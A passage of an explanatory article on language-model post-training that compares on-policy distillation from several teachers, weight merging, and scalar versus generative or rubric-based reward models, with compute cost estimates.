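Other developers have changed the details. DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten teachers and compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because estimates from single tokens made training unstable. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers, keeps only each teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, Moonshot trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three areas and three levels of reasoning effort. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples.

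Lambert says in his slides that the latest GPT models also use the method, but he gives no source, so the claim is hearsay until OpenAI confirms it.

Using fresh, on-policy responses in distillation may matter less than its popularity suggests, and may not always justify the extra computation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation from fixed responses worked as well as the on-policy kind, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with image and text models, merging closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers before any distillation. In another study it cites, on text models, a simple merge closed less than half of that gap.

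### Do reward models still matter?

The case for reward models is strongest where no program can check the answer. People can't read every response in a large reinforcement-learning run to judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. All the recipes above that cover such tasks include a learned scorer. Lambert also says that modern training environments rely heavily on language-model graders for these tasks.

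This argument doesn't show that the scorer must have a scalar head or learn from preference pairs. DeepSeek's generative reward model and Xiaomi's rubric judge also score outputs.

Programs have clearly taken over a large share of the scoring. Xiaomi lists 320,000 tasks for training agents, of which 270,000 are coding or search tasks that mostly come with tests or known answers. That count excludes ordinary conversation, for which the company relies on rubrics. Reinforcement learning has also grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in an estimate Lambert reproduces, puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Scalar reward models could therefore be scoring more responses than they did in 2022, even if they now score only a small part of this training.

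It is harder to say how far prompted judges have replaced human preferences. A judge that was never given a project's preference pairs may still have been trained with RLHF or DPO, and people may have written or checked its rubric. Human preferences then still shape the reward, but through a model trained earlier for other purposes. The developer spends less on labelling but has less control over whose preferences count.

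None of the developers above has published a comparison of the same large policy trained against a scalar reward model, a generative one and a rubric judge. DeepSeek's decision to drop scalar models shows what one capable team preferred, but other teams may have different data and budgets. The large gains in *Rufus-Air* and the losses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* don't show which method works best either, because the two projects used different models, tasks and tests.

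Scalar scores may remain in use partly because they take less compute. For a batch of 512 prompts with eight responses each, a scalar reward model makes 4,096 passes. A judge that considers ten criteria separately writes 40,960 verdicts, each of which can be many tokens long. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tries to reduce this compute by freezing the judge and training a linear classifier to predict, from the judge's internal state, the probability that a response meets a criterion. In effect, this puts a scalar head back on a language model, with a written criterion as part of the model's input.
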